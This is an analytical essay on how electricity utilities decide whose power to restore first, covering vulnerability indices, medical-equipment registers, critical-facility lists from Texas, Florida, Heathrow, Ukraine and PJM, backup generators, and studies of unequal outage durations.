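People can and do dispute published figures. The Australian consumer group PIAC said in its *Submission to AER Values of Customer Reliability Methodology Draft Determination* (2024) that a very short survey can't capture trade-offs that would be too complex even for energy professionals. The AER kept the survey, which it considers objective and rigorous. A New Zealand paper quoted in the Electricity Authority's *Understanding the Value of Electricity to Consumers* takes a middle view, that no single figure is appropriate but that carefully designed surveys work. The AER's reports also show that its value for very large industrial sites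 fell by more than 90% between surveys. Anyone can question that change, but nobody would have known about a similar change in a dispatcher's private sense of what factories are worth.

This is a good argument for publishing whatever price a utility uses, but a weak one for using the same price for every kind of harm. A utility could use the value of lost load to decide whether to restore power to a shopping centre or an office park first, and separately limit how long a person on a ventilator waits.

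### Scores for whole districts

A social vulnerability index is meant to measure need without relying on what people would pay. The best-known American one, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), combines census data on income, household composition, minority status, housing and transport. It scores each census tract, an area that typically has a few thousand residents, by its rank among all tracts. A tract with a score of 0.8 is ranked as more vulnerable than 80% of the others. A formula that multiplies waiting time by the score treats an hour without power in that tract as twice as harmful as an hour in a tract that scores 0.4, but the ranks don't measure how much harm an outage does.

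An area's score can also be an unreliable guide to the people in it. Suppose districts A and B each have 1,000 homes, of which 300 are poor in A and 100 are poor in B. An index based on poverty puts A first, so the 700 better-off homes in A share its priority while the 100 poor homes in B get none. A device-dependent resident would also gain or lose priority depending on their neighbours' incomes.

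Pollack and colleagues call this loss of information "the curse of aggregation" and test its effect in a simulation of Texas. They use a synthetic transmission grid that resembles the real one, and census data to estimate who lives near each point on it. Their scenario uses weather and demand from five days in June 2021. The operator turns off lines that could start wildfires, and can also spend $1 billion on burying lines, at $7 million a mile, so that those lines can stay on safely.

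The comparison plan minimised the total electricity not supplied. Four other plans had the same aim but reserved either 40% of the money or 40% of the reduction in lost supply for vulnerable tracts. The 40% figure came from a Biden administration goal that disadvantaged communities should receive 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments. Two of the four plans identified vulnerable tracts with the CDC index, and two with the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool (CEJST), a federal map of disadvantaged tracts. A last plan used neither and minimised the percentage of demand lost by the worst-affected racial or ethnic group.

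| Plan | Demand not supplied, everyone | Demand not supplied, Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|
| Bury nothing | 1.22% | 2.52% |
| Minimise the total | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| 40% of money to CEJST tracts | 0.35% | 1.07% |
| 40% of reduction to CEJST tracts | 0.45% | 1.41% |
| 40% of money to CDC-index tracts | 0.37% | 1.18% |
| 40% of reduction to CDC-index tracts | 0.37% | 0.88% |
| Minimise the worst group's loss | 0.49% | 0.75% |

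Three of the four index-based plans left Indigenous residents with less power than the plan that ignored vulnerability, and the fourth helped them only slightly. All four also increased the total loss. Protecting groups directly worked better for Indigenous residents, but at a higher cost to everyone else. (Combining it with a 40% share of the reduction for CEJST tracts gave 0.41% overall and 0.79% for Indigenous residents.)

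Pollack and colleagues think aggregation is a likely cause. Even in the tracts with the largest Indigenous shares, Indigenous people make up less than 5% of residents, so the scores mostly describe other residents. The study lists six tracts with above-average poverty, a high wildfire risk and a larger Indigenous share than at least 85% of tracts. Neither index flagged any of them, nor did a version of CEJST that the researchers adapted to wildfire risk in Texas.

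Aggregation is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers also suggest that the 40% rules steered money towards sparsely populated places or expensive lines, where each dollar protects fewer people, and a perfect index could have the same problem. The simulation also relies on averages. It divides each location's lost power among groups by their share of the population, so it can't show whether an Indigenous household would lose power while the house next door kept it. Protecting groups directly helps only the groups that somebody has thought to name, so people with ventilators would need to be named as a group.

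Some researchers have responded by building indices for particular purposes. Pollack and colleagues cite earlier work which found that two general indices did poorly at identifying who suffered most from Hurricane Sandy. *An Equity-Centered Methodology to Mitigate the Consequences of Long-Duration Power Outages* (Dugan, 2024) develops an index with separate scores for health, preparedness and ability to evacuate. This should describe the harm from an outage better than a general score. But the index still scores whole census tracts, so it can show which tract needs a battery but not which house within it.

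### Patients at home

For that, a utility needs a register of people who depend on powered medical equipment. More than 2.5 million Americans do, according to *Outage Management of Power Distribution Systems with Electricity-Dependent Medically-Vulnerable Critical Loads* (Rostamzadeh, Heidari Kapourchali and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites research finding that after the 2003 blackout in New York, people with medical devices at home accounted for 22% of all hospital admissions in a 24-hour period.

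There is no single enrolment total to compare with the 2.5 million, because utilities keep separate registers with different rules for joining. But a utility can make a rough comparison for its own area. The national figure is about one person in 135, so a utility that serves 250,000 people would expect about 1,800 of them to rely on such equipment. If its register has 400 names, it is probably missing many of them.

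Some of the other 1,400 might not qualify, though. Rostamzadeh and colleagues distinguish people who need electricity to survive, such as those on ventilators, from people who need it for independence, such as those with electric wheelchairs. A register limited to life-sustaining devices would rightly be shorter than a count of all devices. Health insurance claims could help find people missing from the register, since the federal government already publishes local counts of Medicare patients who have claimed for powered equipment. However, those counts leave out most younger people and give numbers per area rather than names and addresses.

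A listing on a register often guarantees less than people might assume. ESIG says that utilities *may* offer registered customers special rates, outage notices or priority restoration. Nashville's register gave no priority in widespread outages. Before relying on a listing, a patient would need to know whether it leads to an earlier repair, a phone call or only a database entry.

Even a complete register doesn't rank the people on it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose having experts compare criteria in pairs, then calculating weights from their answers. In their example, the weights were 0.57 for distance from a shelter, 0.28 for type of device, 0.13 for socio-economic status and 0.04 for age. Suppose two homes differ only in distance and device. A wheelchair user scores 0.7 for distance and 0.2 for device, while a ventilator user nearer the shelter scores 0.3 and 0.8. The wheelchair user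 gets power first because their weighted total is 0.06 higher.

That would be reasonable if the ventilator user could get to the shelter. If the road is blocked or nobody can drive them, it could be fatal. The weights don't include how long each person's battery lasts either. A utility could learn more by asking registered people about their batteries and transport than by adjusting the weights.

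### Faults that nobody reports

All of these figures are useful only if the utility knows that the power is out. A utility that relies on calls soon learns of a large outage, but may take longer to learn of a small one. Suppose each affected home has a 2% chance of reporting the outage in the first hour, independently of the others. The chance that the utility hears from at least one of 50 homes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In a district where people are a quarter as likely to report, the chance is about 22%. If 1,000 homes lose power in each district, the utility is almost certain to hear from both. Differences in reporting therefore matter most for small outages, which the usual restoration order already leaves until late.

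The evidence that this happens in real outages is suggestive but limited. Regions of Tallahassee with few repair requests had longer outages than the others, but they may have had less damage, or the same damage and fewer calls. It is impossible to tell which from the number of requests alone, and a utility that ranks by requests treats both cases the same way.

Smart meters could reduce the dependence on callers, since many can send a signal when they lose power. But in Britain, around 25% of homes have no smart meter and over 7% of smart meters aren't communicating, according to Calisen's *Analysing resilience in the UK and around the world*. Together these figures suggest that about three homes in ten would send no signal. Calisen, a metering company, has an interest in drawing attention to this gap. The national figures also don't show whether homes without a working smart meter are concentrated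 in particular communities, which a utility would need to know before using meter signals to rank repairs.

Automated switches also help locate faults, but their coverage is even more uneven. If a utility installs sensors in half its territory, faults there may reach the repair list sooner, even though the utility hasn't changed its priorities.

A utility can measure differences in reporting by checking past confirmed outages. If an outage affecting 200 homes usually brings 20 calls in one district and five in another, then five calls from the second district should count for as much as 20 from the first. That correction can't help when nobody calls, so the utility would also have to send someone to check the places it hasn't heard from.

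## Which facilities count as critical, and what goes wrong with the lists?

A utility can keep a list of critical facilities, such as hospitals and water plants, and restore them before ordinary customers instead of assigning a value to every outage. Staff can use the list in the middle of the night without calculating anything, and most people would agree with most of the entries.

A site can belong on the list because an outage would endanger the people inside it or stop a service that people elsewhere need. The *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, from a joint inquiry by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, and the federal energy regulator (FERC), describes how far the loss of a service can spread. When the Texas city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. In Austin, Houston, San Antonio and other cities, authorities told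 more than 14 million people to boil their water because pipes had broken and power cuts had lowered the water pressure. Many households therefore depended on power at the pumping stations even if their own lights were on.

Officials leave important sites off critical-facility lists, put them in the wrong class, keep the lists from people who need them, or add so many sites that everyone else waits much longer.

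### Gas sites missing from the Texas lists

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled so many Texas power plants that the grid operator, ERCOT, had to order load shedding for nearly three days, cutting 20,000 megawatts at the worst point. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days, and at least 210 died, most of them because of the outages.

Gas-fired plants made up about half of ERCOT's generating capacity, and many of the sites that produce and process their gas need electricity. Cutting power to those sites can reduce the gas supply and therefore the plants' output, which forces the operator to cut off more customers. Local companies had lists of critical customers to protect from load shedding, but most of the gas production and processing sites the inquiry surveyed weren't on them.

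Part of the reason was the form that companies used to apply for critical status for equipment that supplied gas to power plants. Its instructions excluded "field services", and the industry usually counts gas producers as field services. At least one producer had enrolled some of its sites in a programme for customers willing to be cut off in an emergency. Because local companies choose which circuits to cut, ERCOT hadn't anticipated that load shedding would affect gas sites.

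The effect of this omission is easy to exaggerate. NERC attributes 58% of the fall in gas production to freezing and other effects of the weather, and 23.5% (21.5% elsewhere in the same report) to loss of power. The storm itself caused some of those power losses, and the inquiry couldn't separate them from the ones that load shedding caused. Loss of power accounted for 18.1% of the fall in production on the day that began at 9 a.m. on 14 February, which included only the first hours of load shedding. The share had risen only slightly, to 21.6%, by 17 February, when production was lowest, although even an unchanged share of a larger fall would mean more lost gas.

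Of the gas-fired generating units that ran short of fuel, 60% had already failed or lost output by 14 February, before operators shed any load. Protecting the gas sites would probably have made the blackouts smaller, but it wouldn't have prevented them.

Texas rewrote the form in March 2021 to cover gas production, processing and pipelines. A state law passed that June required regulators to write rules for designating gas sites as critical, and allowed the status only for sites prepared to operate in a weather emergency. The condition is sensible, because powering a frozen well uses scarce electricity and produces no gas. NERC similarly recommended protecting a subset of gas sites, those whose loss could reduce the supply to power plants. Applying that test means tracing, before the next cold spell, which wells and processing plants supply which generators.

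### A nursing home in the second class

Twelve patients from the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a Florida nursing home, died after Hurricane Irma in September 2017. The home had lost its air conditioning, and the temperature inside rose.

WLRN, a public radio station in Miami, reported that the home was in a second priority class, behind "critical" infrastructure but ahead of houses. According to the county's mayor, local officials had put it there using guidance from the utility, Florida Power & Light (FPL). FPL's *Update on Broward County Nursing Home* (2017) describes a meeting that March at which the company and the county ranked hospitals and 911 centres higher.

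It is hard to say who decided, because the county chose the class but the utility supplied the guidance and had final approval. WLRN's *Nursing Homes Not On FPL List To Get Power First After Hurricanes* (2018) reports that after the deaths, Broward and Miami-Dade counties submitted top-priority lists that included nursing homes. FPL rejected the lists because they didn't meet its requirements. None of South Florida's more than 1,000 nursing homes and assisted living facilities were in the top class.

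FPL had a practical reason to keep the top class short. In discussing the deaths, HHS, the US health department, points out that many local sites have a claim to be restored first after any disaster. With the same number of crews, adding 1,000 nursing homes could leave some hospitals and emergency centres waiting behind homes that were coping well.

But the class was based on the type of building, and the danger to patients depended on the temperature and how long they could tolerate it. FPL said that part of Hollywood Hills still had power, so a dispatcher who checked only whether the site had any power could have thought it was safe. The utility also said that a hospital across the car park had power. Moving the patients there was another way to protect them, but no repair list would include it. A utility could keep most nursing homes in the second class and move one up as soon as staff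 report that its cooling has failed and its patients can't leave. That would require a phone line that somebody answers and a dispatcher with the authority to change the order.

### What the networks didn't know about Heathrow

Britain's government designates some sites as critical national infrastructure but doesn't tell the electricity networks which ones they are. The consequences became clear after a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London late on 20 March 2025. The fire cut off 71,655 customers, and Heathrow Airport closed.

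NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) found that Heathrow had three separate supply points, each feeding different parts of the airport. Losing any one would stop systems the airport needed to operate. Heathrow knew this and had a plan to reconnect the affected parts through another supply point, which would take an estimated 10 to 12 hours. It considered the loss of a supply point unlikely because it expected the wider network to be resilient.

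National Grid, which owns the transmission equipment, and SSEN, the local distribution company, both said they hadn't known what losing one supply point could do to the airport. NESO, which reviewed the event, said the same. It also operates Britain's electricity system, so it had a role in the event it was reviewing. That calls for some caution about the review as a whole, but less about this finding, which reflects badly on NESO.

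The government restricts the list because it could help an attacker choose targets. NESO explains that network companies' licence conditions generally forbid them from discriminating between customers, so even a site that a company knows is critical has no special claim to be restored earlier.

Top priority for reconnection might not have helped Heathrow much anyway. SSEN reconnected about 42,000 customers within an hour and a half of the first failure by switching them to other substations. The airport still had two working supply points, and its problem was how long it took to rearrange its own network. NESO recommended that operators of critical sites discuss their supply arrangements with the network companies, and that sites with several supply points consider faster switching between them. An airport could tell its network company which systems would stop, and how soon, without either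 seeing the national list.

Government departments are building a database of how critical services depend on one another. When NESO reported in June 2025, the departments hadn't finished the last step, assessing how a failure in one sector would affect the others.

### Ukraine's overlong list

Ukraine rationed electricity during the winter of 2025–26, after Russian attacks on its power system. Most customers lost power in turn on a published schedule, but those on regional lists of critical infrastructure were exempt. In December 2025, the government gave regional administrations two days to check their lists, as UNN's *Regional Military Administrations must review the actual lists of critical infrastructure facilities* reports. Any power this freed up was to go to households.

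Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2025) announced that the review could free at least 800 megawatts. By early January the figure was 911 megawatts, according to the prime minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Svyrydenko*. She said this had stopped the outage schedules from getting worse despite a sharp drop in temperature. Her government ordered the review, and her statement doesn't show how long the outages would have been without it.

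Removing a site from the list adds it to the group that takes turns without power, so each turn can be shorter, though the total shortage stays the same. If a country is 3,000 megawatts short and rotates the cuts among customers who would use 9,000 megawatts, each customer is off for a third of the time, or eight hours a day. Adding 911 megawatts of previously protected demand to the rotation reduces the average outage to about 7 hours and 16 minutes a day. Customers who were already in the rotation gain about three quarters of an hour of power a day, while the newly unprotected ones lose more than seven hours.

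A list of critical facilities can easily grow, because a listed site avoids every scheduled power cut while the extra outages are spread thinly over everyone else. Few people therefore have a strong reason to object to any one entry. Clear criteria would help officials refuse additions. The Razumkov Centre (2026), a Ukrainian think tank, complained that the government hadn't required the energy ministry to define such criteria, and that two-thirds of the protected consumers didn't qualify as critical infrastructure.

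The December review removed two categories from the list. One was customers with a capacity below 100 kilowatts. That rule is simple to apply, but it measures size, and a small site can still be important. The other was sites that shared their connection with several other consumers. Komersant's *Ukraine revises the list of critical infrastructure facilities* (2025) gives fair distribution as the reason, since keeping those sites on had also spared their neighbours from outages.

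### Living on the hospital's feeder

Utilities usually shed load by switching off whole feeders. If a hospital uses two megawatts and the homes and shops on the same feeder use six, the utility has to keep all eight connected to protect the hospital. The neighbours avoid the blackout because they share its feeder. Because of this spillover, a utility can end up protecting far more demand than the sites on its list use.

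Spillover is mostly harmless when crews are repairing storm damage. Once they fix the line to the hospital, the homes along it can have power too, and switching them off wouldn't help anyone else. But in a shortage, the six megawatts that the neighbours use have to come from customers on other feeders.

Texas had an additional constraint in 2021. ERCOT required at least 25% of load to be on circuits reserved for the automatic relays that prevent a total collapse, and operators were supposed to avoid using those circuits for ordinary load shedding. The cuts that ERCOT ordered ranged from 14% to 28% of its peak load. If a fraction *s* of demand has to be off, a fraction *r* is reserved for the relays and a fraction *p* is on protected feeders, then each remaining customer is off for an average of

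*s* / (1 − *r* − *p*)

of the time. The table uses the two Texas figures, *s* = 0.28 and *r* = 0.25, with invented values for the protected share.

| Demand on protected feeders | Demand left to rotate | Average time off per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10.3 hours |
| 20% | 55% | 12.2 hours |
| 30% | 45% | 14.9 hours |
| 40% | 35% | 19.2 hours |
| 47% | 28% | 24 hours |

Each extra 10% of protected demand adds more to the burden on other customers than the last, and at 47% the outages can't be rotated at all. NERC found that Texas companies had difficulty rotating outages because the cuts were large and long and many circuits were off limits. The companies shed some of the circuits meant for the relays, which left less protection against a sudden collapse. Homes on the circuits still held in reserve kept their power, as a hospital's neighbours did. Operators spared these homes during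 the slower emergency because they would have been among the first to lose power in a sudden collapse.

A utility can reduce spillover by giving a hospital its own line, or by installing switches that disconnect the surrounding streets while keeping the hospital on. Both cost money and have to be in place before the emergency. Ukraine chose a quicker solution and removed protection from sites on shared lines. That treats households more equally, but a site's need for electricity doesn't depend on how many neighbours share its line. Any important site that lost its protection would need another source of power.

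### What a backup generator changes

The usual alternative is a generator, and a site that has one can wait longer for the grid. After the North Hyde fire, three large data centres ran on their own generators. SSEN asked them to stay disconnected, or use no more than one megawatt, until another transformer was working. Ukraine applied the same reasoning in a further review in early 2026. Its Ministry of Energy said hospitals, water utilities and social facilities would keep their priority, while other institutions would gradually get generators and give up grid power so that households could use it.

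This works only if the generator works. FPL pointed out that Hollywood Hills was legally required to have a permanently installed, working generator, but the requirement alone could not keep the building cool.

The Texas inquiry provides some evidence about backup equipment in severe cold, although it comes from power plants. In ERCOT's territory, operators tried to switch 14 generating units to a second fuel, usually from gas to oil. Twelve either failed to switch or later broke down or lost output on the second fuel. In the neighbouring region to the north, 37 of 38 units switched successfully. The problems in Texas included leaks, a fire and a unit that had never run on its backup fuel. Gas pipelines did better, with load shedding affecting very few of their facilities. All of them had generators or batteries at their major sites.

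A utility could therefore reduce a site's weight according to how reliable its backup is. Suppose an hour with no power at all in a hospital counts as much as an hour without power in 10,000 homes. If there is a 10% chance that the hospital's generator isn't running, an hour without grid power there counts as much as one in 1,000 homes. The hospital's repair would go ahead of an equally long one for 900 homes but behind one for 2,000. When the generator runs low on fuel, the risk rises and the hospital should move up. If the utility records only that a site "has a generator", a tested generator with four days of fuel would lower the site's priority as much as an untested one with six hours.

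Always restoring power last to sites with generators could discourage nursing homes from buying them, since a home with a generator would wait behind a home without one. But if utilities ignored generators, they could send scarce power to a building that already had enough while another was dark. Requiring certain sites to install and test generators avoids part of this problem, because those sites can't then move up the queue by going without. Inspectors would still have to check that the generators work.

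### Should data centres go first or last?

In 2026, this argument became a national dispute in the United States because data centres use a lot of power and many have generators. The dispute has centred on PJM, the grid operator for more than 67 million people from Chicago to Virginia.

In January, during a severe cold spell, the US energy secretary authorised PJM to tell data centres, factories and other large sites to switch to their backup generators. This was meant to keep power flowing to households, hospitals and other customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026). More orders followed in hot weather. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) describes the order of 30 June. PJM could use it only as a last resort, just before or during the stage of an emergency when operators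 may have to cut off ordinary customers. PJM's request covered sites with a peak load of at least 50 megawatts, which by ERCOT's rule of thumb equals the peak-hour use of 12,500 homes.

In June, PJM also added these generators to its standing emergency procedures, the American Public Power Association reported. When demand reached a record in early July, PJM warned large users to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, but they didn't have to. Spotlight PA (2026) reported later that month that PJM had not yet made any data centre switch, so nobody had yet seen how many generators would start and keep running.

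Under these orders, a data centre can keep working on its own power. PJM also proposed a more permanent rule, under which new data centres of 50 megawatts or more would be first to lose grid power in a shortage unless they brought their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) presents this as a bargain in which a data centre could connect without adding supply if it agreed to be cut off first.

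There is a good case for the bargain. A large new customer that adds no supply makes a shortage more likely, and its owners can decide in advance whether to accept the risk or pay for generators, a choice that households already on the grid don't have.

Data centres may need protection because other services depend on them, just as power plants depended on the Texas gas sites. A hospital's records or an ambulance service's dispatch software may run in a building many miles away. But another data centre of the same size might be doing work that could wait until tomorrow, such as training an AI model, and a grid operator can't tell the two apart by how much electricity they use. Putting all data centres on the critical list would repeat Ukraine's mistake, and cutting all of them first could repeat the one in Texas. As with gas sites, the operator would need to know what stops working when a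 particular site loses power, but data centre companies may not want to disclose that.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The ruling leaves the matter largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). Within days, the federal government issued another emergency order, which again allowed large customers to be directed to backup power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). If the states now adopt different rules, two similar data centres on the same regional grid could be treated differently in the same shortage.

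## Who waits longest, and is the ordering rule the cause?

Most homes aren't on any critical-facility list. How long they wait depends on the damage, the layout of the network and the usual rule of reconnecting the most customers first. Income and race aren't among these factors, but researchers have found that poorer or minority communities waited longer than others after several American disasters. The evidence for this gap is fairly strong, although studies disagree about whom it affects. There is much weaker evidence that the ordering rule causes it, because researchers rarely know which other repairs a crew could have made.

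### Eight hurricanes in the Southeast

Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023), in *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, compared 588 counties in nine southeastern states after eight hurricanes between 2017 and 2020. For each county, they measured the time from the peak of the outage until fewer than 5% of customers were without power. They estimated how this time varied with the four parts of the CDC's social vulnerability index: socioeconomic status, household characteristics, minority status, and housing and transport. Their model controlled for the number of customers who lost power, population, area, wind speed, flood risk and the type of utility, and accounted for the state, the storm and conditions in neighbouring counties.

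Outages lasted 6.1% longer, or about 170 additional minutes on average, for every ten-point rise in a county's percentile rank for socioeconomic vulnerability. If that holds across the scale, a county at the 80th percentile waits about 42% longer than one at the 20th. The other three parts of the index had no statistically significant relationship with outage length, but Ganz and colleagues warn that those estimates are too imprecise to show that race or housing makes no difference. Among counties with at least tropical-storm winds, those that ranked higher for minority status had shorter outages, while poorer counties still had longer ones.

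The size of the socioeconomic effect is uncertain. The effect was positive in seven of the eight storms but statistically significant in only two, and it fell to about 3.9% per ten points when the model left out the other parts of the index. County averages can't show whether a poor town waited longer than a rich suburb nearby. The study also counts an outage as over once 95% of customers have power, so it leaves out the people who waited longest.

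### Texas in 2021

The Texas blackouts are a useful comparison because many came from load shedding, so local companies had to choose which feeders to switch off. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness's *Disaster Response and Equity* reports that about 70% of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours over the week.

Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, surveyed 753 households by telephone in eight Texas metropolitan areas. After adjusting for income, home ownership, the severity of the cold and other characteristics, they estimated that Black householders went 58.6 hours without power and non-Hispanic white householders 34.8. The gap for piped water was similar, at 57.0 hours and 31.6. Neither income nor being Hispanic made a clear difference to the length of the power outage. Because only 81 of the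 householders were Black, their power outages could have been anywhere from about 35% to 112% longer than those of white householders. People were also recalling events from five months earlier.

Shah (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images of lights at night to estimate who lost power in each census block group, an area that in Texas typically has fewer than 2,000 residents. In the fifth of areas with the largest minority shares, 33% of people lost power, compared with 18–19% in the fifth with the smallest. Within the same county, the odds of losing power rose by about 1% for each extra percentage point of minority residents and by 7.8% for each extra $10,000 of median income. The predicted chance of an outage was highest in wealthy areas with large minority populations, at 70–80%, compared with 30–35% in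 the wealthiest mostly white areas.

The satellite estimates closely matched Austin's own outage counts by ZIP code, but in Houston they missed about a quarter of the places where sensors detected an outage. Clouds also hid more than half the state on three of the four nights.

Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, reached a different conclusion about income. They found longer and more extensive outages among both low-income and minority groups in Harris County, which includes Houston. But they inferred outages from changes in people's activity, and activity can also fall when residents leave to stay with relatives.

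These studies measured different things, so their results can differ without any being wrong. Shah estimated who lost power, while Grineski and colleagues asked how long people were without it. For example, a rich area could have many short outages while a poor area has a few long ones. All three studies found some racial gap, so the evidence on race is more consistent than the evidence on income. However, Grineski and colleagues cite an internet survey that found minimal differences in outage length between racial and ethnic groups, although it included no statistical tests and didn't account for other characteristics.

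### Crews and votes in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria cut power to all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and the public utility, PREPA, took more than 425 days to restore it completely. *Energy inequality and clientelism in the wake of disasters* (Tormos-Aponte, García-López and Painter, 2021) uses PREPA's records of where and when it sent repair crews. The records cover 18,614 deployments, with a median wait of 78 days.

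The governor's party appointed PREPA's executives and could remove them, as the governor did three times during the recovery. Opposition mayors accused the utility of favouring the party's towns. Tormos-Aponte and colleagues tested this by comparing municipalities that the governor had won in 2016 with those that the main opposition candidate had won. The median wait for a crew was 74 days in the governor's municipalities and 83 days in the opposition's. After the researchers adjusted for urban density, nearby hospitals, social vulnerability, flooding and other factors, the difference fell to about 2.5 days, with an uncertainty range of a few hours to nearly five days.

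Poverty doesn't seem to explain this difference, because poorer municipalities were more likely to support the governor's party. Differences in damage might explain it. The study had no record of damage to the grid, so it used wind speed and whether a site was within two miles of flooding. Neither was significantly related to how soon crews arrived, which suggests that they were poor measures of the repairs needed. One of the study's checks on whether opposition towns had more damage compared average wind speed (40.8) with the share of deployments in opposition towns (0.59), but these are in different units, so comparing them can't show whether damage differed. The researchers separately report that opposition support and damage weren't correlated, but that finding relies on the same weak measures.

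The large number of deployments also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because there are only 78 municipalities and every deployment in the same municipality has the same election result.

*Clientelism and Corruption in the Wake of Disasters* (Tormos-Aponte, Prudencio and colleagues) classifies handing out disaster aid to win votes as clientelism, the giving of resources in exchange for political support. The crew records are consistent with clientelism, but they don't show anyone ordering a crew to a politically friendly town. As with the Nashville emails, someone would need to compare each assignment with the other jobs waiting at the time.

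Other differences in Puerto Rico were much larger than the one between political parties. Crews reached fully urban areas about 30 days sooner than areas with no urban land, and sites within two miles of a hospital nearly eight days sooner. The industry's published rule would produce both differences. More vulnerable areas also waited longer, with an estimated difference of 17.5 days between the bottom and top of the study's own vulnerability index. That figure is hard to interpret because the model included both the overall index and the four scores that make it up. A simpler comparison comes from San Juan, where crews took less than 40 days on average to reach the affluent Condado area and more than 100 to reach a nearby public housing project.

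These records show when a crew was sent but not when power returned. Satellite data can help fill that gap, and Tormos-Aponte and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Román and others that used it to find socioeconomic disparities in Puerto Rico over six months. However, lights running on a generator can look like restored grid power in satellite data. Since richer people are more likely to own generators, this could make the gap in grid service between rich and poor areas look larger than it was.

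### Losing power or waiting for it

Some places lose power more often than others, and a better repair order can shorten those outages but can't prevent them. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* reports that the most vulnerable quarter of US counties had a median of three outages of eight hours or more a year, compared with one in the least vulnerable quarter. However, counties with the most Medicare patients using medical equipment at home had a median of one, while other counties had two.

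Two recent studies disagree about how much of the gap comes from repairs. An and Kim (2025), in *High-resolution analysis of power outages and extreme weather events exposes environmental injustice*, used 18 months of daily outage data by ZIP code from California, Texas and Georgia. They found worse outages in Black, Hispanic and low-income communities than in white and richer ones of similar density, and slower restoration in minority communities. They found little evidence that past underinvestment or greater exposure to hazards caused these differences, which makes the restoration process a more likely cause.

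Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, argue that the clearest disparities arise before restoration begins. They used satellite images of 30 hurricanes from 2012 to 2024 to estimate which census tracts went dark, how much light they lost and how much had returned after 30 days. Tracts with higher minority-status scores were more likely to go dark. Recovery was slower in tracts that scored higher for housing and transport vulnerability, a measure that includes mobile homes, crowded housing and households without a car.

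The table shows how these two results changed as the researchers made stricter comparisons. Each figure is the change in percentage points for a ten-point rise in a tract's rank.

| Tracts compared | Chance of going dark, by minority status | Lost light back after 30 days, by housing and transport |
|---|---|---|
| Same hurricane | +3.50 | −0.40 |
| Same hurricane, adjusted for tree cover | +1.66 | −0.29 |
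| Same hurricane, adjusted for tree cover and paving | +0.70 | −0.24 |
| Same hurricane and county | +1.96 | −0.23 |
| Same hurricane and county, adjusted for tree cover and paving | +1.16 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Same hurricane and utility | +3.39 | −0.42 |

The gaps are almost the same within a single utility's territory, so they don't come from minority or badly housed communities having worse utilities. But most of the gap in who loses power disappears after adjusting for tree cover and paving. Falling branches can't explain this, because tracts with larger minority populations had fewer trees on average. Tree cover was more likely a stand-in for how built-up a tract was.

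The study counts a tract as dark if it loses more than a fixed amount of light, so a bright city tract can qualify by losing a small share of its light, while a dim rural tract could lose nearly all of it and not qualify. Some of the racial gap in measured outages may therefore come from differences in brightness. Lim and colleagues point out that trees and paving could also be part of how segregation led to worse infrastructure, in which case adjusting for them would hide a real injustice.

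The timing of the study's images also weakens the claim that these disparities arise before restoration. The study looks for outages in images from the second to the fourth day after landfall. By then crews may have been working for days, and a neighbourhood that they reconnected on the first day would look as if it had never lost power. Some of the disparity the study finds in who lost power could therefore be the result of early repair decisions.

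The recovery gap is small. After 30 days, the average tract had recovered 77% of its lost light, and tracts at the 75th percentile for housing and transport vulnerability had recovered about two percentage points less than those at the 25th. For minority status, slower recovery was statistically clear only in comparisons within counties. The study excludes Puerto Rico, which had some of the longest outages of the period.

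### How a rule that ignores income can produce a gap

Suppose a storm cuts off 1,200 customers in a city district and 1,200 in a poorer rural one. The city district has four damaged lines with 300 customers each, and the rural district has twelve with 100 each. One crew repairs all sixteen, and each repair takes three hours. The table gives the average wait in hours under three possible repair sequences.

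| Order of repairs | City district | Rural district | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers first | 7.5 | 31.5 | 19.5 |
| Alternate between districts, then finish the rural lines | 12 | 30 | 21 |
| Random, on average | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Under the usual rule, the poorer, rural district waits 24 hours longer, although the dispatcher has no information about income. The rule accounts for the whole gap when compared with a random order, but for only six hours of it when compared with alternating between districts, because the rural district needs three times as many repairs and would wait longer under alternation too. The rule's effect therefore depends on which order the crew would otherwise have followed, and any claim about its size should include that order.

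The example also shows why it is hard to control for damage. Both districts have 1,200 customers without power, so they would count as equally damaged in a model that measures damage by the number of customers affected. A researcher using that model could then attribute the extra wait to poverty. Ganz and colleagues control for the number of customers affected, along with wind and flood risk, but not for the number of repairs.

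Other causes could produce the same pattern, and the three studies with the most detailed controls measured them only in part:

| Possible cause | How it could lengthen the wait | What the studies used |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier damage | More repairs for the same number of customers | Ganz and colleagues: customers out, wind, flood risk; Tormos-Aponte and colleagues: wind, flooding; Lim and colleagues: wind, distance from the storm's track |
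| Older equipment | More breakages, and parts that are harder to replace | Lim and colleagues: age of housing |
| Distance from a substation | More line that can break before power reaches the home | No direct measure |
| Tree cover | More fallen branches and blocked roads | Lim and colleagues: tree canopy seen by satellite |
| Low density | Fewer customers reconnected by each repair | Ganz and colleagues: population and area; Tormos-Aponte and colleagues: urban share of land; Lim and colleagues: paved surface |

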